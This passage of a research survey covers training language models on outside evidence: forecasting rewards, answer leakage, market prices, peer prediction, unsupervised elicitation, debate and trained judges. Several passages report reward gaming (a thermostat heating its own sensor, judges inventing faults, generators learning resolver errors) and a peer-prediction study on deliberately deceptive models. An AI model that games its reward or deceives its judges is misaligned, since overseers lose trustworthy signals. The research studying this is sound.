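*Future-as-Label* comes from Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells training data of this kind. The team trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions using the logarithmic score. They tested it on 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus and 500 generated ones.

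| Brier score (lower is better) | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Median of seven forecasts by the same model | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, a model seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

The original model scored barely better than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time. Training on outcomes helped a lot, while taking the median of seven forecasts, a kind of consensus, hardly helped.

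Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, OpenForecaster, on their 52,183 questions and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. It beat GPT-OSS-120B on a version of the Brier score and Qwen3-235B on accuracy when tested on 302 later questions from news sources it hadn't trained on. The larger models had no forecasting training, and all three are now well behind the frontier.

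Their choice of reward solved a problem specific to open questions, where a model can avoid guessing by answering "Unknown". The model gives one answer and its confidence $q$ in that answer. Under their version of the Brier score, an answer with a chance $c$ of being right has an expected reward of $2cq-q^2$. This is highest when $q=c$, where it equals $c^2$, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.01, almost the same as answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the guess's expected reward to 0.11 without changing the best confidence, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. When the model was trained on accuracy alone, its confidence figures scored lower than if it had given zero confidence to every answer.

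In FutureWorld, Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. The models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) The researchers tested every day's version of each model on the same 500 questions, so easier questions can't explain the trend. On a separate benchmark, some of the trained models beat GPT-5.4 with web search. The trial was short, and it shows only that delayed rewards can work.

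A model can forecast better without knowing more about the world. In the comparison of five scoring rules, training GPT-OSS-120B with the Brier score improved its own Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165, where lower is better. Always answering 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved "yes", would score 0.204. Training also roughly halved the model's calibration error, but its chance of ranking an event that happened above one that didn't rose only from 72% to 75%. The model therefore seems to have improved mainly at putting numbers on its beliefs.

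Ye and colleagues found that training a model to forecast made it somewhat better at finding evidence and much better at drawing probabilities from it. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search a dated news archive and forecast events from the betting site Polymarket. On questions with several possible answers, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. Other models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better when given the articles that the trained version had found instead of the untrained version's. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better.

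Outcome training may also make a model's errors less like those of other models. Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions, which raised its score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models tested. (Always forecasting 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100.) In the best combination of five forecasts, two came from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that combining them added little.

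### The noise in a single outcome

When an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 100% scores better than a forecast of 70% every time the event happens, so training gives the worse forecast the higher reward in 70% of cases. The 70% forecast scores better on average only because the 100% forecast is penalized so heavily when the event doesn't happen. Smaller differences between forecasts are harder to detect. With the same true probability, it takes about 340 independent events before the average advantage of forecasting 70% over 60% is twice its standard error.

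In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis that appeared online in June 2026, Levy (2025) measured how much this noise impairs training. Levy trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75, using three different rewards. The first depended on the distance from the correct answer, as if the true probability of every event were known. The second treated each answer as the probability of a simulated coin flip and scored the model's number against the result, either 0 or 100. The third covered only the format, so it gave no information about the correct answer. After 512 problems, the model gave the right answer about 75% of the time with the known answers, but only 65% with the coin flips, slightly below the 67.5% it reached with the format reward.

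That result probably overstates the problem. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets dividing rewards by their standard deviation and says this weakens the results on outcomes. The division pushes forecasts towards 0 or 100, which is wrong for problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. The projects that trained successfully on single outcomes mostly left the division out and used thousands of questions. A model should still learn more per question from a known probability than from a single outcome, which is Levy's main point.

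Noise in outcomes cancels in a large batch, as random label errors do, only if the events are independent. One election can settle hundreds of questions about appointments, tariffs and court cases. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a forecaster who bets everything on one candidate and answers all the other questions accordingly. Half the time, this forecaster beats every honest one on the benchmark. If a training set covers the same period, the winning bet will look like skill on hundreds of questions, and the resulting errors will be coherent. Xu and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that only rationalises what happened.

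Developers can get more from each event by asking about it repeatedly. Ye and colleagues had their model forecast 1,028 events on several dates each, for a total of 3,965 forecasting tasks. Using several dates per event lowered the Brier score to 0.626, while using one date lowered it only to 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. They show the model how predictable the same outcome was at different times, though they don't add independent outcomes.

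Delay is a harder problem for live training. FutureWorld's questions resolve within about a day, but 36% still had no available answer when the system checked, so it discarded them. A question about next year's economy would provide no reward until next year, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Live training therefore favours short-term questions, and nobody has shown that skill at forecasting tomorrow's events carries over to events years away.

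### Answers that leak into the past

Replay avoids the delay, but the answer already exists, and the generator may find it. Many developers rely on search engines' date filters to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google's filter and 55% with DuckDuckGo's.

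Some sites had updated old pages without changing their dates. Others showed links to new articles beside old ones. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another long-range missile, the filter returned a 2016 article with a headline in its margin about a December 2023 launch. On 93 questions with such leaks, GPT-OSS-120B's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with strongly leaking ones. The same model had judged which pages leaked, but its ratings mostly agreed with those of human readers.

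If a leaked hint moves a forecast halfway from where it would otherwise have been to the actual outcome, the error halves, so the squared error falls by 75%. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses this calculation to show why even a faint memory of an event can inflate a model's scores so much.

They also show that a common test for leaks doesn't work. Developers often check whether a model does better on events from before the end of its training data. But the training data is more informative about events close to that date, so a model with no leak can show the same pattern. Four of five leading models failed a version of this test on questions that had all resolved after the models' training data ended. Telling leakage from recent knowledge requires additional evidence, such as results from a comparable model whose training data ended earlier.

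A model trained on questions that leak their answers learns the wrong skill. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 questions without removing the answers from their wording, it became worse at forecasting. The same kind of training helped once they removed the leaks. Telling a model to ignore later knowledge isn't enough, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell when they learned something.

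A fixed archive is less likely to leak the answer than a live search. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites and gave the model only articles from at least a month before the resolution date. If a developer has to use live search, several imperfect safeguards can help. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a date filter with a model that checks the results for leaks, date limits on other tools and a block on the websites used to resolve the questions.

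None of this removes what the generator memorised before the forecasting training began. *Future-as-Label* tested Qwen3-32B on forecasts from February 2025 onwards, but the model came out in April 2025, and Chandak and colleagues note that its developer gives no official end date for the training data. Some test outcomes could therefore have been in that data, but probably not many, since the model scored about as well as a coin flip before the forecasting training.

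### Which questions get an answer

Knowing that a question has resolved can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows in 2025 that the question has resolved can deduce that the answer is "no". The fix is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now.

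Questions written from news articles have another bias, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. One dataset included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use shortcuts like this to answer more than 80% of one dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. A generator could also earn high rewards by learning how question writers choose their subjects.

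Filtering for clear answers narrows the subject matter further. Chandak and colleagues discarded 60% of their drafts, mostly because the article didn't settle the question, and later removed all questions with numerical answers. FutureWorld discards questions that haven't resolved on time, including some about postponed and cancelled events. A model trained this way gets little practice at forecasting delays. It may be well calibrated on questions that pass the filters and overconfident on those that don't, and a test set built with the same filters wouldn't reveal the overconfidence.

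The resolver can also be wrong. In *Future-as-Label*, the resolver is a Gemini model that reads news, so it shares the weaknesses of any judge that relies on retrieved documents. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that its language-model agents resolved about 95% of questions correctly. If the errors are random, an event with a true probability of 70% appears to happen 68% of the time, which does little harm. But an event with a true probability of 1% appears to happen 5.9% of the time, and the best-scoring forecast rises to match. Systematic errors are worse because the generator can learn them. For example, if a resolver overlooks events that only local newspapers cover, the generator will learn to forecast what the resolver finds rather than what happened.

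### Market prices as labels

A developer can avoid both noise and delay by using betting market prices as labels. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens costs 70 cents, the traders together put the probability at about 70%, and the developer can use that price immediately.

Levy trained small Qwen models this way on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's cross-entropy, which measures how far its probabilities are from the market's, fell from 1.66 to 0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.62. This shows that the small model learned to imitate the market from a short news summary, but not that it forecast events better than Claude, because the test, like the training, used market prices as labels.

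A market price is a consensus, but the traders who form it lose money when they are wrong. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and prices as trading variance for bias. For an event with a probability of 70%, a single outcome has a variance of 0.21, while a price that is off by five percentage points has a squared error of 0.0025. The average of 84 independent outcomes has the same expected squared error as that price. The average keeps improving with more outcomes, but the price's error remains, so a model trained on such prices will converge to the traders' mistakes, just as it would to those of any biased verifier.

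For now, traders make smaller errors than models do. In Ye and colleagues' tests on Polymarket events, every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a worse logarithmic score than the market. These models could therefore learn a good deal from market prices, but the prices would be poor labels for a model that already forecasts better than the traders.

Prices can also get into training by accident. FutureWorld doesn't stop its models from searching betting sites, and a model that copies the current price will earn a good Brier score. The outcome still decides the reward, so copying is rewarded only when the market is right. But the model learns to look up a consensus, which won't help on questions that nobody is betting on.

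### Forecasts that change the outcome

All the systems so far assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. This assumption certainly holds for past events, but it may fail if people act on a model's forecasts, as when a prediction that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money.

Suppose publishing a forecast $p$ changes the probability of a bank failure to $0.1+0.8p$. A forecast of 0.5 is accurate, because it makes the probability 0.5, but its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. A forecast of 1.0 makes the probability 0.9 and a forecast of 0 makes it 0.1, and each has an expected penalty of only 0.10. The scoring rule therefore rewards the forecasts that make the outcome most predictable, even if they make the bank likely to fail. The experiments described here did not have this problem, because the models either forecast events that had already happened or made forecasts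 that nobody used. Developers could continue to avoid it by withholding training forecasts until the questions resolve.

### Measurements and the case for experience

Some forecasting questions are already about measurements. One FutureWorld question was whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a certain day would be between 84 and 85°F, which a thermometer reading can settle. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, want measurements to play a much larger role in training. In a 2025 essay, they argue that AI is entering an "era of experience", in which systems learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

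VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* reports that they believe progress from human data alone is slowing, and that a system needs data that improve as it does. Their argument about the reward would hold even if human data were unlimited. An expert who judges a plan before anyone tries it can reward only what the expert already recognises as good. A reward based on what happens when someone carries out the plan can favour an idea that the expert would have rejected.

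Their examples include health assistants, tutors that follow a student for years and systems that run their own scientific experiments. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the rewards would come from signals such as resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and test results. People could still give feedback, but it would be on consequences, such as how a cake made from the system's recipe tastes.

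Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, which generated more than 100 million proof steps of its own. But most real-world feedback is slower and less reliable than Lean's proof checking.

Actions also take much more work to score than forecasts. One outcome can score eight forecasts of the same event, but scoring eight proposed experiments means running all eight. Advice to patients is even harder to score, because a patient who follows one piece of advice can't show what another would have done. The patient's heart rate may also fall for unrelated reasons, so isolating the effect of the advice requires a comparison group, preferably a randomly chosen one.

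A measurement can be accurate and still be a poor reward. A thermostat rewarded for a comfortable temperature would get the same reward for warming its own sensor. A health assistant rewarded for a low resting heart rate might recommend drugs that slow the heart, whether or not the patient needs them. The heart rate sensor provides outside evidence about the heart rate, but it doesn't test the developer's assumption that a lower rate means better health.

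Bereket and Leskovec trained a language model on real measurements without running new experiments. They used published results from a large study in which biologists altered genes with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and measured the activity of other genes in individual cells. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, received the name of an altered gene and a description of a possible effect, and estimated the probability that the effect was strong. The reward was the logarithmic score of this estimate against the laboratory result. The test questions were about altered genes that weren't in the training questions.

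| After training | With division by the standard deviation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| Chance of ranking a strong effect above a weak one | 69% | 72% |
| Accuracy | 67% | 68% |

Without the division, the model's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, so noisy biological measurements can work as labels. The model was only modestly better at telling strong effects from weak ones than random guessing, which would rank them correctly half the time. The study had been public since 2022, so some of its conclusions may have been in the model's earlier training data, although the model is unlikely to have memorised the measurements themselves.

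The model's calibration is also specific to the dataset, which Bereket and Leskovec balanced so that half the effects were strong. If only 5% of effects are strong in a new set of experiments, an effect to which the model gives a 90% probability of being strong has about a 32% chance of being strong. A biologist would have to correct for this before using the forecasts to choose which genes to test.

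## What can be done where no outside check is available?

No document can show whether a research programme deserves ten years of funding. Events may eventually show it, but by then the model that gave the advice will be obsolete. Researchers have tried four substitutes for a check on such questions: rewarding judges for informative reports, searching for the labels that best fit a model's own knowledge, having models argue in front of a judge, and training a judge on questions that do have answers. Each depends on an assumption about the models or the questions. The experiments mostly use questions with known answers, because otherwise researchers couldn't score the results.

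### Paying judges for informative reports

The simplest scheme pays two judges whenever their verdicts match. As in the Consensus Game, they can earn the maximum by always answering "correct". *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) calls this an uninformative equilibrium, in which every judge gives the same report whatever they observe.

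Judges who start out honest can drift into an uninformative equilibrium, where they give every item the same report. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers graders who form a detailed impression of an essay but can report only "high" or "low". Suppose they all report "high" above some cutoff. A grader whose impression falls exactly at the cutoff does best to report whatever the others are more likely to report. If that is "high", the grader gains by lowering the cutoff, which makes "high" still more likely. The cutoff keeps moving until everyone reports "high" for every essay, or "low" for every essay if it started moving the other way. Some patterns of impressions allow a stable informative equilibrium, but the uninformative equilibria are usually stable too.

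Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays for information instead of matches. A judge's report $a$ earns points if it improves the prediction of another judge's report $b$:

$$\text{score} = \log P(b \mid a) - \log P(b).$$

In the original method, the operator knows how often honest judges would give each combination of reports. Suppose half of all answers are correct and two judges are each right 80% of the time, independently. They agree on 68% of answers, and an honest judge scores 0.07 on average. A judge who lies while the other is honest averages −0.21, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both always report "correct", each scores log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 every time. Kong and colleagues show that truth-telling typically isn't the highest-scoring equilibrium, and that modifying the scoring rule can make it so.

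Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, doesn't require the operator to know any probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The other rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{information score for answer } k = \log\frac{\text{share who gave } k}{\text{typical predicted share for } k},$$

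where the typical prediction is a geometric mean.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Everyone believes that 90% of people would say "yes" if it were the capital, and that 60% would say "yes" even if it weren't, because Philadelphia is the state's largest city. Suppose also that people consider both possibilities equally likely before they take their own opinion into account. Those who think the answer is "yes" then predict that 78% of people will say "yes", and those who think it is "no" predict 66%.

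| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave the answer | 60% | 40% |
| Average predicted share | 73% | 27% |
| Information score | −0.20 | +0.42 |

The majority wrongly answers "yes", but "no" is more popular than people predicted. Given what they believe, people in both groups expect a higher score for answering honestly. Someone who thinks "yes" expects to score 0.02 for saying so and −0.33 for saying "no", while someone who thinks "no" expects 0.17 for saying so and −0.12 for saying "yes".

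The serum has worked with people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* asked participants which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented ones. In later work by Prelec and colleagues on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer produced 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, according to MIT News.

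The predictions supply an estimate of how often people would give an answer even if it were false, which was missing in the example of the accused suspect with a bad reputation. People often have some idea of this. Those who know that Harrisburg is the capital, for example, also know that many others don't. If only 8% had said "no" when everyone expected at least 10%, the serum would have favoured "yes". A language model can also predict what other models will answer, but its predictions come from the same training as its own answers. Using the serum on models therefore relies on them knowing how popular a misconception is better than they know the subject.

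### Peer prediction with language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a different reward in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. One model answers questions, and several others judge each answer correct or incorrect. A program divides the questions into two batches. For each pair of judges and each batch, it counts the four combinations of verdicts in a two-by-two table and calculates the table's determinant, which is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. The reward is the product of the two batches' determinants.

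| Two judges' verdicts in each batch of four | Determinant | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the same two answers and reject the rest | 2×2 − 0×0 = 4 | 16 |
| Both accept everything | 4×0 − 0×0 = 0 | 0 |
| Each combination occurs once | 1×1 − 1×1 = 0 | 0 |
| One judge reverses every verdict | 0×0 − 2×2 = −4 | 16 |

A judge who always answers "correct" now gets no reward. But a judge who reverses every verdict gets the same reward as an honest one. Chen and colleagues deal with this by keeping each judge close to a starting policy that they assume is truthful.

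Their proof also assumes that the judges' reports are independent given the true answer. They argue that this holds because the models run separately, but models that run separately still share mistakes. Suppose two independent judges are each right 80% of the time, and half of the answers are correct. If both judges instead accept the longer half of the answers and reject the rest, their expected reward is almost eight times as high, even if length has nothing to do with correctness.

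This is a general problem. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied students who grade one another's essays. Every grader can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. They proved that when judges share such easily observed cues, no payment based only on their reports can guarantee that careful, honest grading pays best, unless the operator already knows how the judges' impressions are distributed.

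Chen and colleagues had three judges, each with about 7 billion parameters, adjust their verdicts over ten rounds without changing their weights. The judges' majority vote scored 87.0% on a set of hard school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On a broad test of academic subjects, it scored 70.7%, compared with 60.0%. Much of the gain came from the two weaker judges, which improved by more than 25 percentage points on the science questions. The strongest judge alone had already scored 82.9%.

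On graduate-level science questions, the vote's accuracy rose from 18.1% to only 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The judges probably had too little correct knowledge for the game to amplify. This is worrying because many claims without an outside check are at least as hard as these questions.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train a model on full written answers. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, both with and without being given another model's answer. The other model's answer scores well if it raises that probability.

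In one peer-prediction experiment, researchers damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of Llama answer questions, one of which was told to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer answers that scored highly under peer prediction. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge restored less. The same peer-prediction training hardly changed an undamaged model, so it seems to have removed the deception without adding knowledge.

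A small expert can be an advantage, because an expert that could work out the answer itself would learn little from reading another model's. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once two participants were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter expert did better, although its results were mixed when three of the four deceived. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the models are numerous and varied enough, but the proof doesn't cover models that deceive together.

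The method also worked much better in some subjects than others. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Claims that nobody can check probably have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics.

Gao and colleagues suggest dropping the comparison between judges. A trusted grader checks a random share of the essays. Students earn a payment for agreeing with the trusted grades on those essays and get a fixed payment for the rest. Suppose a careful student agrees with the trusted grader 80% of the time and a careless one 50%, and 6% of the payment would make up for the extra effort. Careful work is then worthwhile if the chance of a check is at least 0.06/0.30 = 20%. This scheme gives stronger guarantees than combining such checks with the peer-prediction schemes they examined,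 and it needs fewer checks.

### Labels that fit what a model knows

A pretrained model may already represent whether a claim is true, even if it doesn't always answer accordingly. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to find that representation without labels. The model reads each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe, the same kind of simple classifier described earlier, turns the model's internal activity into a probability for each version. Training then minimises

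$$(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. A pair of 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025, while 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a character in the prompt likes the film under review. It does this by giving 1 and 0 when the character likes the film, and 0 and 1 when the character doesn't. Truth is therefore only one of a huge number of perfect solutions. Training tends to find whichever feature stands out most in the model's internal activity, which in their experiments was sometimes the character's opinion.

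Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to narrow the choice with a method called internal coherence maximisation. It searches for true-or-false labels $y_i$ for a whole set of examples $x_i$ that maximise

$$U = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions}).$$

The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the others. The second part prevents solutions such as labelling everything "true".

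For example, a model might label four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Consistency requires one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. The model can predict the labels most easily when they mark honesty and correct code as more harmless, because this matches its concept of harmlessness.

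The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the program picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. Sometimes it also keeps a change that doesn't raise $U$, so that the search can recover from early mistakes.

| Accuracy | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on supplied labels |
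|---|---|---|---|
| Is a maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is an answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels in the first two rows are gold labels. Those in the third come from a single human annotator per example, which may explain why the model's own labels did better. Wen and colleagues also had a model guess which of two blog posts a man had written. After this training, it was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

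They then used the method to train a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety, where answers are hard to check, and worse on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another reward model, so they don't show that the chat answers were better by an independent standard.

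The method works only for concepts that are already natural to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. Its labels matched the reader's preferences no better than chance. The model's judgments of poems don't depend on whether they mention the sun, so making its labels consistent can't reveal that preference.

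A popular falsehood poses the opposite problem, because it may be very natural to the model. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that simpler methods produce labels of similar quality. One has the model label examples repeatedly, using its previous labels as a guide. They warn that such methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent, prominent and wrong.

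### Tests with something more prominent than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of these methods on harder data, though not internal coherence maximisation itself. In one experiment, a model had to identify which of two maths solutions was correct. They picked one solution at random and added a remark that a character agreed with it. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the change was extra punctuation, and less than two when it was a different tense, presumably because these changes stand out less to the model.

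The results were worse on real statements by politicians and other public figures. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. A developer who trained on those labels would reward one side's claims without seeing any inconsistency in the labels.

Another test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct label. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics. Every method that used no labels for these tasks was about as confident about the politics as about the maths. Combining many probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped with some of these problems but didn't reliably solve any.

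Canavan and colleagues used gold labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". A developer without labels would have to guess, so the reported results are somewhat better than that developer could expect. The developer also wouldn't notice if a method had found the wrong feature.

### When argument helps a judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one step. A judge who picks a step at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. But an opponent who has found the mistake can point to it, so the judge needs to assess only that step.

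Debate assumes that at least one side can find a mistake and that the judge can recognise it. If both debaters believe the same falsehood, neither will challenge it. If they disagree about a boiling point that no one has measured, neither argument contains a step the judge can check.

Verified quotations can give the judge outside evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judge hadn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without help, and model judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped weak judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but their results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

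Models given no evidence or arguments can follow the majority. In *One Axis, No Brake* (Illinois Institute of Technology, 2026), Hu asked models multiple-choice questions, told them how many peers had chosen another answer, and let them answer again. One Qwen model correctly explained that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. When all three of its peers gave the reverse explanation, it adopted theirs.

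To block only the changes that replace a right answer with a wrong one, a safeguard needs a signal of whether the original answer was right. Hu tested whether the models' stated confidence, token probabilities or internal activity could provide that signal. Given one right and one wrong answer, the best signal for each model and test picked out the right one between 64% and 89% of the time. Hu estimates that a safeguard would need about 96% to stop groups of models from converging on shared errors. A classifier that read the models' written reasons for changing their answers did no better than chance.

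These collapses occurred when groups of models repeatedly revised their answers. On questions about common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus at least 71% of the time, compared with at most 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. The tipping point was close to Hu's prediction that a group needs 36% to 39% of its members to be right at the start.

Increasing the group from 6 to 24 models made no difference. Mixing different models didn't help either. Mixed groups scored 60% to 66%, while their best members alone scored 71% to 77%. Showing a model some disagreement did reduce the damage. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers disagreed among themselves.

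Hu mostly tested small open models, and in the basic protocol they saw only how many peers chose each answer, so the results don't show that real arguments would fail in the same way. But a judge who can't assess the arguments may be left with similar cues, such as how many debaters agree and how confident they sound.

### Training the judge where answers can be checked

A developer can also train a discriminator on questions with known answers and then use it on questions whose answers are unknown. This assumes that whatever the discriminator learns to recognise in the first set also marks good answers in the second.

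Proofs in ordinary language are somewhat harder to check than final answers, because an answer key can't show whether a proof's reasoning is complete. For DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, experts graded proofs as sound (1), sound apart from minor gaps (0.5) or fundamentally flawed (0). A language model then learned to predict and explain these grades.

The judge could earn that reward by giving the right grade while inventing faults to justify it. DeepSeek therefore trained a second judge to check whether the reported faults were real. The generator earned reward for proofs that the first judge graded highly and for assessing its own proofs accurately. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

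As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to grade. DeepSeek had the judge examine each new proof many times and used the second judge to confirm any faults. In the last rounds, this process replaced the experts completely. If no examination found a confirmed fault, the proof counted as sound. If the judge missed a subtle gap every time, the proof would be wrongly labelled sound, and training on that label would reward similar gaps later. The experts' original grades were outside evidence, but the accuracy of these later labels depends on the judge making different mistakes each time it reads a proof.

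Canavan and colleagues tested a much larger step, from comparing numbers to detecting malicious computer commands. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones using labelled comparisons, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two, then applied it to commands. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time. None of the methods that learned from unlabelled commands exceeded 75% when at least 99% of those commands were safe.

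With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same approach reached only 67%. The probe also tracked political leaning instead of factual accuracy, as did most of the methods that used no labels. Labels on easy questions can rule out an irrelevant feature only if that feature varies across the questions. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so training a probe on them does not teach it to ignore political leaning.

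Evidence is also mixed on whether a generator's own improvement transfers to other subjects. In 2025, Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other subjects. In a controlled comparison using only mathematical training data, gains from reinforcement learning transferred better than gains from imitating worked solutions.

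Yang and colleagues point out in their survey of training beyond human supervision that an open-ended task may have several good outcomes, and that which is best can depend on context, preferences or long-term consequences. Training a judge on questions with one right answer, as in mathematics, gives it no practice at weighing several good outcomes against each other.

Progress on the two kinds of task has been very uneven. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed Lean's checks. That same month, Hong reported that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any of the open-ended tasks. Missing rewards are a plausible cause of this gap, but we can't tell from this comparison how much they explain, because the proof had expert guidance and a fixed goal, while Epoch's tasks also required models to work out what a good result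 would look like.

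## How should outside evidence enter training, and how is the result tested?

How outside evidence enters training depends mostly on how much time and money a check takes. Lean can check every proof that a generator writes, but an expert can read only a small share of its research plans. The results of a check can be used directly as the reward when every answer can be checked. Otherwise, a discriminator has to learn from the few checked answers and judge the rest.

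### Six ways to supply the evidence

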